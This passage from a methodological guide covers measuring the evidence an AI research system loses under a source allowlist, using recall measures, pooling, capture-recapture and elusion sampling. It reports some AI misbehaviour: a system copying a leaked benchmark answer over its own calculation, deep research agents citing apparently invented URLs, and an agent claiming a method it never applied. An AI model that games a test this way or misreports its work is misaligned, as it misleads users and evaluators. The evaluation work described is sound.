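or about 1 to 21 points. With 400 questions and the same percentages, it would narrow to about 6 to 16.

The rate can also mislead when the list makes the system more consistent. If open runs answer yes to a disputed question 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, while restricted runs always answer yes, an open and a restricted run disagree 30% of the time. Two open runs disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The list has eliminated one of the two answers, yet the rate is 30 − 42 = −12 points, which suggests that it did no harm. The operator can catch this by also repeating the restricted run and subtracting the average disagreement within the two groups from the disagreement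 between them, which gives 30 − (42 + 0)/2 = 9 points.

### How far the medical results carry over

The medical figures are a poor basis for predicting how often an allowlist will change an AI report's conclusion, because the shorter searches that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tested were mild restrictions. Even the weakest, Embase alone, missed only 14% of the trials in the typical meta-analysis that Ewald and colleagues recalculated, because the big medical databases index many of the same journals. The two AI agents described earlier lost 39 and 63 points of recall without a library login, and five permitted websites may overlap much less than three databases do.

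Missing evidence was also less likely to change the answers to the questions studied, because the researchers chose only reviews that had reached a conclusion, mostly about whether a treatment works. Ewald and colleagues expect larger differences for less prominent outcomes such as side effects, the kind of outcome in the semaglutide example.

A systematic review follows a fixed protocol for which studies count and how to combine them, so a shorter search that finds the same studies produces the same meta-analysis. A language model has no such protocol unless the operator supplies one, and it can weigh the same ten pages differently each time. Some of the effect of a source list may therefore come from how the model processes a smaller set of pages. The conclusion-change rate cannot separate this from the effect of the missing evidence.

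Cochrane's full search is a reasonable standard for judging a shorter one. An open web run is a weaker standard because it may draw on a content farm or a planted forum post, in which case restricting the sources could improve the conclusion. Even in medicine, the studies that Marshall and colleagues lost by using only PubMed were more often of doubtful quality. Of those studies, 65% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they randomised patients, compared with 49% of those they kept. The conclusion-change rate measures only how often conclusions differ, so someone still has to check which conclusion the evidence supports on each changed question.

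A low rate can be misleading too, because the model may repeat the usual answer from its training whatever the list excludes. Operators can check for this by running the questions again with search turned off. If the conclusion stays the same without any sources, that question is a poor test of the list.

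## Which measures besides answer accuracy reveal excluded evidence?

Most tests of AI research systems report accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Accuracy is a poor way to judge a source list because it can stay the same when the list excludes a lot of evidence, and can fall even when the list excludes none. Seven other measures work better, and they complement the conclusion-change rate, which shows whether the conclusion changed but not which evidence was excluded. Most of the seven need a reference set, the findings that a good answer should contain, and the next section covers how to build one.

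### Why accuracy can miss the loss

Answer accuracy can fail to reveal excluded evidence because the model may already know the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without any tools on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard questions for web-browsing systems. One model got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search systems from the AI company Perplexity on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed whether the systems could search the whole web, a single site or nothing. On questions like these, even an empty allowlist might appear to have no effect on accuracy.

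One remaining source may also be enough for a correct answer. If ten sites give the date a law took effect and the list keeps only one, accuracy stays the same, but the system can no longer check that page against another.

Short-answer tests ignore breadth as well. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, wrote 900 prompts, many of which ask for a complete list, such as every country that meets certain conditions on population and measles vaccination. They score each answer by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

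$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best system had an average F1 of 81.9% but gave exactly the right set of items for only 66.1% of prompts. For another 10.3%, it gave every correct item plus some wrong ones, so it missed at least one correct item on about 24% of prompts.

F1 can still rise when a source list lowers recall. Suppose 20 correct items exist, and an open run returns 12 of them along with 8 wrong ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. A restricted run then returns 11 correct items and no wrong ones, so recall falls to 55% while F1 rises to 71%. Many of the benchmark's sample prompts also name the source to use, such as the World Bank. An allowlist that includes the named source would lose little on those prompts, so the results don't show how the allowlist would perform on open-ended questions.

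Accuracy does fall when a restriction removes everything that supports the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* also had six models search a fixed library with all the supporting documents removed. On average they answered 6.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 26.1% when they did not search at all. The library still held documents that only looked relevant, and these apparently led the models to miss questions they could answer without searching. This is an extreme case, because few allowlists remove every supporting page while leaving so many misleading ones.

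### When accuracy falls but no evidence is lost

Blocking a site can lower accuracy because the site held leaked test answers. Researchers publish many benchmarks online with their answers, and a research system can find those answers during the test. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. For about 3% of the questions in three benchmarks, the Perplexity systems retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets. In one case, one system discarded its own calculation and gave the published answer instead.

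When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. That lowers accuracy on a whole test by at most half a percentage point (0.03 × 15 ≈ 0.5).

Leaks can be far more common on tests that many websites copy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open research system from Alibaba on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, the system retrieved pages containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test.

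An allowlist of official health sites excludes the exam-preparation sites, forums and code repositories where the leaks are found. Turning search on raised the Alibaba system's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72% to 87%. Some of that gain would disappear under the allowlist even if every useful medical page remained, and an operator could easily mistake the drop for lost evidence.

One remedy is to drop every question for which either run retrieved the test's own answer, then compare the runs on the rest. Automatic detection will miss some leaks. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of those that human annotators identified on one benchmark. Another remedy is to write new questions. The 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* all depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test, and every model scored below 2% on them without search. New questions also prevent models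 from answering from memory, though only until the answers spread. Each question still has one short answer, so the test doesn't measure breadth.

### Reachable recall, weighted by importance

Reachable recall, as used so far, treats every finding as equally important. To correct this, an operator can give each finding *f* a weight *w*:

$$R_{\text{reach}} = \frac{\sum_{f \in F} w_f\, a_f}{\sum_{f \in F} w_f}$$

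*F* is the reference set, and *a* is 1 if the system can open a permitted page that contains the finding, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose again that the system can reach only two of the four semaglutide findings from earlier, the European regulator's conclusion and the loss of lean mass. Unweighted coverage is 50%. If the operator gives patients' own descriptions a weight of 1 and the other three findings a weight of 3 each, coverage is 6/10, or 60%. Someone studying patients' experience would choose different weights and get a lower figure for the same list, so the operator should set the weights before checking which findings are available.

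Reachable recall needs no AI run at all, only someone to look for each finding on the permitted sites.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked research systems to write the related-work sections of 63 new computer science papers, which summarise earlier research. The systems could search only arXiv, a free archive of papers. Just over 63% of the references that the human authors had cited were on arXiv, so reachable recall was about 63% for every system.

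### Separating the list's fault from the search's

Suppose a restricted run retrieves 42 of 100 findings. The operator needs to know whether to lengthen the list or improve the search. If *A* is the set of reachable findings and *H* the set that the run retrieves, then

$$\frac{|H|}{|F|} = \frac{|A|}{|F|} \times \frac{|H|}{|A|}$$

or restricted recall = reachable recall × recall within the reachable part. If 60 findings are reachable, the split is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the list has put 40 findings out of reach while the search has missed 18. A different list might give 0.84 × 0.50 = 0.42. Recall is the same, but now the search misses 42 findings and the list only 16, so adding more sites would help less than searching better.

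The split also shows why coverage loss alone can understate how much evidence a list excludes: open runs miss most of the evidence too. In *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares AI systems with expert literature reviews, the best research system found 20.9% of the papers that the experts had cited. If a list excluded 40% of those papers and the system found the same share of the rest, recall would fall to 12.5%, a coverage loss of only about 8 points.

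A narrower pool can also make searching easier, which further hides the loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, studied AI agents that search stored records of past conversations. Limiting the search to the records of the person concerned excluded none of the required evidence, and the share of that evidence found in the top 20 results rose from 43.2% to 53.3%. An allowlist could have a similar effect by removing distracting pages. Suppose an open run can reach all the required evidence and finds 50% of it. With an allowlist, reachable recall (the share of required evidence that can be reached) falls to 60%, but the search finds 70% of what is reachable. Total recall then falls only from 50% to 42%, although the list excludes 40% of the required evidence.

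The split wrongly counts a miss as a search failure when an excluded page would have supplied the right search term, as in the "sarcopenia" example. An operator can check for this by giving the restricted run the queries from the open run. If recall within the reachable part goes up, the list was also excluding pages that would have supplied useful search terms.

A published recall score may count only the references held in one source. OpenAI's deep research scored 18.7% on Patel and colleagues' measure of how many important references a system finds. But a run given only the important references on arXiv scored 100%, so the measure apparently leaves out references held elsewhere. If 63% of important references are on arXiv, the same share as for other references, recall of all important references was nearer 0.63 × 0.187 ≈ 12%.

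### Essential findings in the final report

The reader gets the report, not the pages behind it, so an operator also needs to check what the report contains. If *V* is the set of essential findings and *G* the set of findings in the report, recall of essential findings is

$$R_{\text{ess}} = \frac{|V \cap G|}{|V|}$$

This measure comes from TREC, a series of search-technology evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 2003, its assessors have listed the facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets, marked each as vital or good to have, and checked each answer for them. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model both to list the nuggets and to check the answers. The model reads the relevant documents, keeps a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, and judges whether an answer supports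 each one fully, partly or not at all.

A report can touch on most parts of a question while leaving out half of the essential facts, and measuring topic coverage alone would not show the omission. The top run listed in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) scored 0.80 on coverage of sub-narratives, the separate parts of a long question, but 0.50 on the strict measure of vital nuggets, the essential facts.

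Recall of essential findings doesn't show why a finding is missing. An experiment in *DeepScholar-Bench* suggests how much the writing step can lose. Patel and colleagues gave their own system the important references directly, so it did not have to search. Its text contained 52.8% of the nuggets when it had all of these references and 48.7% when it had only those on arXiv. Leaving out the references held elsewhere lowered coverage by about 4 percentage points, while the system omitted nearly half of the nuggets even with the full set.

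### Exclusion or neglect?

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) distinguished between evidence that a system could not get and evidence that it had but did not use. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or the text of a drug label. In the controlled part of the experiment, each model received ten search results that always included a page with the current fact, so any outdated answer resulted from a failure to use available evidence.

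Accuracy on direct questions was 86 to 95%. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when models relied on search snippets without opening a page, compared with 1.3% when they opened and cited one. Gemma 4 endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the relevant page among the search results, and it had not opened any page in those 14 cases. It endorsed none when the same page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

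An approved site can still supply outdated evidence. In a test with live search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checked a claim about who runs PayPal by searching only paypal.com. It got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed a chief executive who had left five months earlier, citing an old article on the site.

Models may neglect retrieved evidence more often in longer research. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked four models after they retrieved a supporting document. The evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, though the models may have used it later in some cases.

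An operator can add neglect to the split with one more factor:

$$\frac{|G|}{|F|} = \frac{|A|}{|F|} \times \frac{|H|}{|A|} \times \frac{|G|}{|H|}$$

This holds as long as every finding in the report came from a retrieved page. Findings the model supplied from memory need to be counted separately. Suppose that of 100 findings, 60 are reachable under the restriction, the system retrieves 42, and 28 reach the report. Of the 72 missing findings, the source list excluded 40, the search missed 18, and the system retrieved 14 but left them out. If the system had access to the open web and still retrieved 70% of reachable findings and reported 67% of those, about 47 findings would reach the report (100 × 0.70 × 0.67), a gain of 19 rather than 40.

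### Which kinds of evidence are missing?

A modest average loss can conceal the total loss of one kind of evidence. To find out, an operator sorts the findings into groups by type of source, language, region and date, and calculates recall for each group *g*:

$$R_g = \frac{|F_g \cap G|}{|F_g|}$$

In an invented example, 30 of 40 findings are available in English and 10 only in other languages. An open run reports 18 of the English findings and 5 of the others, while a restricted run reports 17 and none. Overall recall falls by 15 points, from 57.5% to 42.5%, but it falls by only about 3 points for the English findings and by 50 points for the others.

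This measure is noisy when groups are small. In a group of 10 findings, each finding accounts for 10 percentage points, so the operator should pool many questions before drawing conclusions. The measure also can't reveal a kind of evidence that the reference set lacks.

Search engines' date filters let newer material through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested filters that should return only pages from before a cutoff. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff, partly because websites update old articles. Recording when each finding first became public is therefore safer than comparing runs with different date settings.

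### Opposing positions

A list can also remove one side of a dispute, as happens when a system reads journals' account of drug trials but not the regulator's files. Coverage of opposing positions is

$$C_{\text{opp}} = \frac{\text{opposing positions that the report presents with evidence}}{\text{opposing positions in the reference set}}$$

An opposing position is any answer supported by at least one credible finding, other than the report's own conclusion. That conclusion is excluded because counting it would give a completely one-sided report on a two-sided question a score of 50%.

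The operator should require evidence for each position, because readers learn almost nothing from "some experts disagree." The measure also gives every position equal credit, so a report can score well by treating a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one. A planted claim could enter the reference set as a position if nobody checks its source.

Some evaluations ask a language model to rate breadth directly. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to score each report from 1 to 5 for coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth, then averages the five scores. If a report's breadth score falls from 5 to 3 and its other scores stay at 5, the average falls only to 4.6. A judge without a list of expected findings may not notice the loss of breadth at all. This may be why the rubric score in the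 Cornell Tech blocking test hardly changed while the number of sources fell.

### Independent origins

To avoid counting copies of the same evidence as separate support, the operator can take the sources $S_c$ cited for each main claim *c*, trace each one back to the trial, dataset, document or witness that it relies on, written *o(s)*, and count the different origins:

$$N_c = |\{o(s) : s \in S_c\}|$$

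A useful summary is the share of main claims with at least two origins. It falls when the restriction leaves claims with only one origin, a change that accuracy and recall of findings do not detect. If a claim rests on five origins in the open run and one in the restricted run, the answer may be identical, but an error in that one origin could now make the claim wrong.

Tracing a claim to its origin takes work, and the origin is often missing from news articles. Separate origins can also share a bias, for example when one company paid for all the trials.

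### Does the report disclose the gap?

When a list keeps out a finding, the report can at least warn the reader that such evidence may exist elsewhere. Let *M* be the findings that no permitted site contains and the report omits, and let $M_d$ be those that a specific warning in the report covers. Gap disclosure is then

$$D = \frac{|M_d|}{|M|}$$

If a list excludes 40 findings and the report's warnings cover 10 of them, the rate is 25%. A warning such as "this report did not search European regulators or patient forums" counts as covering findings from those sources. A general statement that the research may be incomplete should not count, because any report could then score 100% by adding one sentence. *M* leaves out findings that were on permitted sites, because the list did not cause the report to miss them.

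Gupta and colleagues want systems to distinguish "not found yet" from "does not exist", but their scoring does not reward a system for telling the user which applies. In one of their examples, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held the answer, said it could not open the file, and stopped. Another system kept searching and got part of the answer. The partial answer is more useful, but if a system had to stop at the unopened file, the user would still want the report to mention it.

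Operators should also count false warnings, where an answer addresses the question but still says the material is insufficient. Readers who see these warnings often will learn to skip them. In the Icelandic archive test, the published percentages imply that about half of the answers that addressed the question included such a warning.

### How reliable are automatic judges?

Checking hundreds of findings by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use a language model to do it. Pradeep and colleagues compared their automatic method with NIST's human assessors and found strong agreement on how systems compare when scores cover many questions. They have not shown the same agreement for individual questions.

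One example in the paper shows how much an answer's score can depend on the list of nuggets used to judge it. For a question about African rulers and the slave trade, the paper prints five nuggets from an automatic list and five from a list that people had edited, with judgments of the same answer. The answer fully supported 2 of the 4 vital nuggets shown from the automatic list, and it supported the only vital nugget shown from the edited list.

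Judges also have trouble deciding what is important. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, the judge agreed with most human annotators 83% of the time on whether a nugget was vital. The printed percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so this figure may rest on as few as 12 nuggets. The judge agreed with people 66% of the time on whether a reference was important, when chance would give about 50%. It missed nearly half of the references that people considered important.

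Errors of this kind tend to make a source list look less harmful. Suppose a judge recognises a finding that is in the report with probability *s* and wrongly reports an absent one with probability *p*. Then

$$R_{\text{measured}} = p + (s-p)\,R_{\text{true}}$$

and the measured difference between two runs is only (*s* − *p*) times the true one. With *s* = 0.85 and *p* = 0.05, a true loss of 20 points appears as 16. The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both reports, so the judge should not know which run produced which. If people check a sample of its decisions, the operator can estimate *s* and *p* and correct the result.

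### The seven measures

| Measure | What to calculate | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reachable recall | Weight of findings on readable permitted pages ÷ weight of all findings | Evidence the list puts out of reach | Whether the system finds the rest |
| Split of restricted recall | Reachable recall × recall within the reachable part | Whether the list or the search is at fault | Leads that the list cut off |
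| Recall of essential findings | Essential findings in the report ÷ all essential findings | Important omissions that reach the reader | The step at which each finding was lost |
| Recall by group | Findings of one kind in the report ÷ all findings of that kind | Losses concentrated in one source type, language, region or period | Kinds of evidence missing from the reference set |
| Coverage of opposing positions | Opposing positions presented with evidence ÷ all opposing positions | One-sided reports | How strong each position is |
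| Independent origins | Different origins behind each main claim | Several citations of the same evidence | Biases that separate origins share |
| Gap disclosure | Excluded findings that a specific warning covers ÷ all excluded findings missing from the report | Reports that present a limited search as a complete one | False warnings, which need their own count |

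## How can missed evidence be estimated when nobody knows the full set?

Most of the measures above divide by the size of a reference set, and nobody has a complete set for the live web. Blair and Maron could sample a closed collection of 40,000 documents, but the web has no fixed size and no index of which documents are relevant to a given question.

An operator can use a collection that people have already judged, merge the results of several searches, estimate what all the searches missed from the overlap between them, or sample the pages that the filter removed. Each method tends to err in particular directions that anyone quoting its results should know.

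### A fixed collection with judged documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attaches a fixed library of web pages to OpenAI's BrowseComp questions. The researchers gave the 1,266 questions and their answers to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find web pages supporting each clue. It produced nothing usable for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because at least one of the pages failed to download. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours marking the passages that justified each clue, and searched for more pages where the evidence fell short. In the end, 830 questions passed.

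Each question has 6.1 evidence documents on average, including 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the answer. The library also includes about 76 pages per question that Google returned for simpler versions of the questions, added to make searching harder. It has 100,195 documents in total.

An operator can score a source list on this library without running a model. Each document has a web address, which is also included in *BCP-Link*, by Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026), a version of the library with its hyperlinks restored. For each question, the operator calculates the share of evidence documents that are on permitted sites. This is reachable recall, with documents in place of findings. The operator can also use the 63,371 restored links to find some of the excluded pages that would have led to permitted ones.

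Counting documents can make a list look worse than it is. According to *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a typical question has two documents that contain the answer, and some questions have as many as ten. Any one of them is enough. Suppose a question has six evidence documents, two of them gold (labeled as containing the answer), and the list permits three, including one gold. The document share is 50%, but the answer is still available. Some labels are also wrong. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) found a gold document repeated word for word among a question's other evidence, and gold documents that didn't contain the answer. It is therefore worth removing duplicates and reporting, alongside the document share, the share of questions that keep at least one gold document.

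The library also allows a controlled test with a model. For the experiment described earlier, *LiveBrowseComp* built a search index without evidence or gold documents. An operator could instead remove only the documents on excluded sites and run the same questions on the full and reduced indexes. The web and the search engine would stay the same between runs.

The main weakness is that a fixed collection understates what the live web holds. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents, and annotators confirmed that the rest were answerable. So the documents are sufficient, but nobody tried to collect everything relevant. The annotators searched further only when o3's pages were insufficient, so a second site with the same fact could easily be left out of the collection or wrongly included as a distractor.

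*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined searches in conversational test collections that were scored as failures under the existing labels even though the results contained the answer. With one search method, the answer in 41% of these cases was in a document that the collection's makers had added as a distractor for the same question.

When Chen, Ma and colleagues added millions of pages from another web collection, they had to treat all of them as irrelevant because nobody had judged them. With their best search method, the share of evidence documents among the top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages may have been useful, as the researchers point out, but answer accuracy with that method fell too, so many were probably distractions. They tested this with only two fairly weak models. (The paper calls the enlarged library roughly 10 times larger. At 9,771,311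 documents, it is nearly 100 times larger.)

These gaps cause errors in both directions when scoring a source list. Permitted pages outside the library may carry the same evidence, which would make the list's score too low. Dropping questions with pages that software could not download makes the score too high, because it leaves out publishers that block AI systems. The number of findings lost will also be too low for open-ended research, since a puzzle with a one-line answer needs only a few findings.

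*CMASS* (2026) addresses part of the problem by moving existing questions onto ClimbMix, a web collection that NVIDIA assembled for training models, so nobody chose the pages to suit the questions. The ClimbMix release used in *CORE* (2026) has 553 million documents, but it identifies each one by its position in the dataset's files. An operator would need to find the web addresses elsewhere before applying a list of sites.

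### Why one open run cannot serve as the reference

When operators test a restricted system on their own questions, they can't reliably treat an open run's findings as the full set and count how many the restricted run also found. Two open runs can differ so much that even an unrestricted system would fail this test.

*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran one commercial system ten times on the same prompt. It compared the reports by Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two reports share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was about 0.12 for the organisations, models and other entities named, and just over 0.01 for cited URLs. Two reports with 50 citations each and one in common have an overlap of

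$$\frac{1}{50+50-1} \approx 0.01$$

If the first of these reports were the reference, the second would have a recall of 2%, even though its sources were unrestricted. Further runs also produced new entities, and the total showed no sign of levelling off by the tenth run.

That was one prompt on one system, and others vary less. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran the same research prompt three times on each of several products. Even for the most consistent product, about 70% of the references changed between any two runs. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) sent repeated queries to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search. For large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same sources, compared with 24.6% for small ones.

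An open run may include bad evidence and can miss good evidence that the restricted run finds, so it can serve as a comparison for the restricted run but not as ground truth. Both runs need to be scored against a reference set that doesn't depend on either one alone.

### Pooling several searches

One way to build such a set is to merge the results of many searches. In early retrieval research, people judged every document for every question, which is practical only for small collections. TREC, the NIST evaluation series, was the first to use pooling instead, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). In pooling, several systems search the same collection, people judge the merged results, and every document outside this pool counts as irrelevant.

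To pool results for a research question, an operator would:

1. Run the question several times without a source list, using more than one research system and search engine if possible.
2. Collect the pages, extract the findings, and merge findings that say the same thing.
3. Have people judge each finding's relevance and credibility without knowing which run it came from.
4. Count how many of the accepted findings the restricted run also found.

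Citations need checking before they enter the pool. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI's system cited 41 URLs per question on average and Gemini's 113. Across the two, 16.2% of the URLs did not open and 10.7% appeared to be invented. A page that has disappeared may have held real evidence, so it is worth looking for an archived copy before dropping the citation.

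For example, if one open search returns 40 relevant findings and another returns 30, with 20 in common, the pool has 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 findings. If the restricted run returns 24 of them, its recall against the pool is 24/50, or 48%.

Pooling depends on searches that are numerous and varied enough to find most of the relevant material. Relevant items that every search misses are left out of the denominator, so the recall estimate is too high. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that TREC's pools gave a reliable comparison of systems but overestimated recall. Running one product many times helps less than adding a different search engine or a specialist database, because pages that one engine ranks poorly may be missing from every run.

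Medical librarians call the same idea relative recall, and one of their tests shows how much the result depends on the denominator. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* used 2,014 trials from existing reviews to test search filters, which are stored queries that pick out one type of study. The broadest filter retrieved 1,422 of the 1,456 trials in MEDLINE, a relative recall of 98%. Measured against all 2,014 trials, it would be 71%. The second figure is the relevant one for a source list, because the first leaves out everything that the chosen database lacks.

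A pool can also be unfair to a run that did not contribute to it. If the restricted run finds a relevant page that no open run found, and nobody judges it, the page counts as irrelevant. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect by removing the documents that only one family of search models had found, one family at a time. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems across three of four datasets. Judging each new system's extra documents corrected all 19. An operator should likewise have the restricted run's extra pages judged and add the relevant ones to the pool.

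A quick check is to compare the share of unjudged pages in each run. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains that if this share differs greatly between two runs, missing judgments may account for the gap in their scores, though having many unjudged pages is not a problem in itself.

### Using the overlap to estimate what every search missed

Ecologists developed a method called capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch another group. If two-thirds of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about two-thirds of the population. Epidemiologists now apply the method to patient databases, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes.

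In the pooling example, the first search found 20 of the 30 findings in the second. If it also found two-thirds of everything, its 40 findings imply a total of about 60. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula, a version of this calculation that works better with small numbers. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number found by each search and *m* for the number found by both,

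$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{21} - 1 \approx 59.5$$

So about 60 findings exist, and both searches missed about 10 of them. The pool's recall figures fall accordingly:

| Run | Findings | Recall against the pool (50) | Recall against the estimate (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First open search | 40 | 80% | 67% |
| Second open search | 30 | 60% | 50% |
| Restricted run | 24 | 48% | 40% |

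The restricted run returned 60% as many findings as the first open search, whichever total the operator uses. Pools are therefore better for comparing runs than for measuring how complete any one run is. NIST likewise treats scores from pooled collections as relative, not absolute.

The estimated total in this example has a standard error of about 5, which gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70 and puts the restricted run's recall between 34% and 48%. That range accounts for chance but not for a failure of the method's main assumption, that finding an item in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other.

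Web searches usually break this assumption, because they favour the same prominent pages. Suppose 100 findings exist, half prominent and half obscure, and each search finds 70% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search then finds 40, and they share about 25. The formula gives

$$\frac{41 \times 41}{26} - 1 \approx 64$$

This estimate is closer to the truth than the pool of 55 but still far too low, so the recall calculated from it is still too high. A document that no search engine has indexed cannot appear in either search, so the overlap between the two searches cannot be used to estimate how many such documents exist.

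The estimate can also be too high if the two searches share little because they cover different material, as a search in English and another in Japanese may. Failing to recognise that two pages carry the same finding also inflates it. If an operator counted URLs instead of findings, the two reports with 50 citations each and one in common would give an estimate of about 1,300 (51 × 51/2 − 1). There may well be 1,300 pages that the system could have cited, but many would repeat the same findings.

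With more than two searches, statisticians can model how the searches depend on one another, but the estimate varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that estimated how many articles a medical review had missed. One gave 82 (95% range 52 to 128) and the other gave 127 (86 to 186). For a second review, the estimates were 140 and 188. An operator who reports only one model's range will make the estimate look more certain than it is.

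A simpler option with several runs is the Good–Turing estimator, which *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) traces back to counting unseen species. It divides the number of findings seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If five open runs report 120 findings, counting repeats, and 18 of these appeared only once, then about 18/120 = 15% of the findings from another similar run should be new. This helps an operator decide whether another run is worthwhile, but it doesn't give the total number of missing findings.

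Anyone who delegates the calculation to an AI agent should check that the agent did it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) gave an agent a task that called for capture-recapture. The agent named the method in its answer, but had only scaled up from small samples. It had downloaded the document fingerprints needed to find the overlap, but never used them.

### Sampling what the filter removed

The methods so far search again for missing evidence, but an operator can also examine what the filter discarded. Lawyers do this in discovery, where each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. After software discards most of the files, an elusion test checks a random sample of the discarded files to estimate elusion, the share of them that are relevant. In *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, a 2023 US case published by FindLaw, a court ordered one company to run this test on emails that its search terms had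 missed.

For a research system, the discarded files are the search results on excluded sites. Suppose a restricted run found 40 relevant items, and its queries also produced 2,000 different results that the filter removed. The operator draws 200 of these at random, and judges find 6 relevant. Then

$$\text{lost} \approx 2{,}000 \times \frac{6}{200} = 60, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{40}{40+60} = 40\%$$

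The filter removed more relevant items than the run found, even though elusion here is only 3%. In an extreme example from Grossman and Cormack's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020), 1% of a collection is relevant and a search returns nothing, yet elusion is only 1%. To interpret elusion, readers also need the size of the excluded set and the number of relevant items found.

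Six is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A standard 95% interval for 6 out of 200 (the Wilson interval) runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. That is 28 to 128 lost items, and hence a recall of

$$\frac{40}{40+128} \approx 24\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{40}{40+28} \approx 59\%$$

Checking 800 results and finding 24 relevant would narrow the range to about 31–50%, or slightly further, because 800 is a large share of the 2,000.

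Lawyers often choose a sample size that gives a less precise estimate than it seems to. The law firm Sidley, quoting the same decision, gives a typical sample of 1,000 to 2,400 documents, calculated for a 2% margin of error. Grossman and Cormack point out that this means 2% of all the excluded documents. With 2,000 excluded results, the estimate of missed items would have a margin of 40 either way, as many as the run found in total.

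Small samples also tend to overstate recall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a case with 1,000 relevant documents among the 2,000 retrieved and 3,000 among the 100,000 not retrieved. True recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%. When the unretrieved sample contains nothing relevant, the estimate is 100%, so people testing their own system have an incentive to sample as little as possible. For the semaglutide operator, with 40 items found, a sample of 200 with nothing relevant in it would still be consistent with about 38 lost items and a recall near 51%.

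The 40 items that the run found need checking too. According to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. If judges accepted only 30 of the 40, recall would be 30/90, or 33%. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing the samples of found and discarded documents, so that reviewers apply one standard without knowing which documents the software discarded.

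Using a language model as the judge is risky here because so few of the discarded pages are relevant. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, a small model called phi-4 accepted 59% of the passages that people had marked as relevant and 8% of those they had rejected. With these error rates, it would accept about 19 pages in the sample of 200:

$$6 \times 0.59 + 194 \times 0.08 \approx 19$$

This implies 190 lost items instead of 60 and a recall of 17% instead of 40%. Stronger models should do better, but even a 2% false acceptance rate would add about four pages to the six real ones. People should therefore check every page the model accepts and some that it rejects.

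The method assumes that the restricted run's queries would have found the missing evidence. But a run that could read the excluded pages might have picked up new search terms from them, such as "sarcopenia". The 2,000 results leave out anything that only those terms would have found, so the method underestimates the loss. Counting pages overstates the loss, because several of the 60 may report the same finding, or one that the run had already found on a permitted site. The operator can correct for this overcount by comparing the relevant pages in the sample with the run's findings and with one another.

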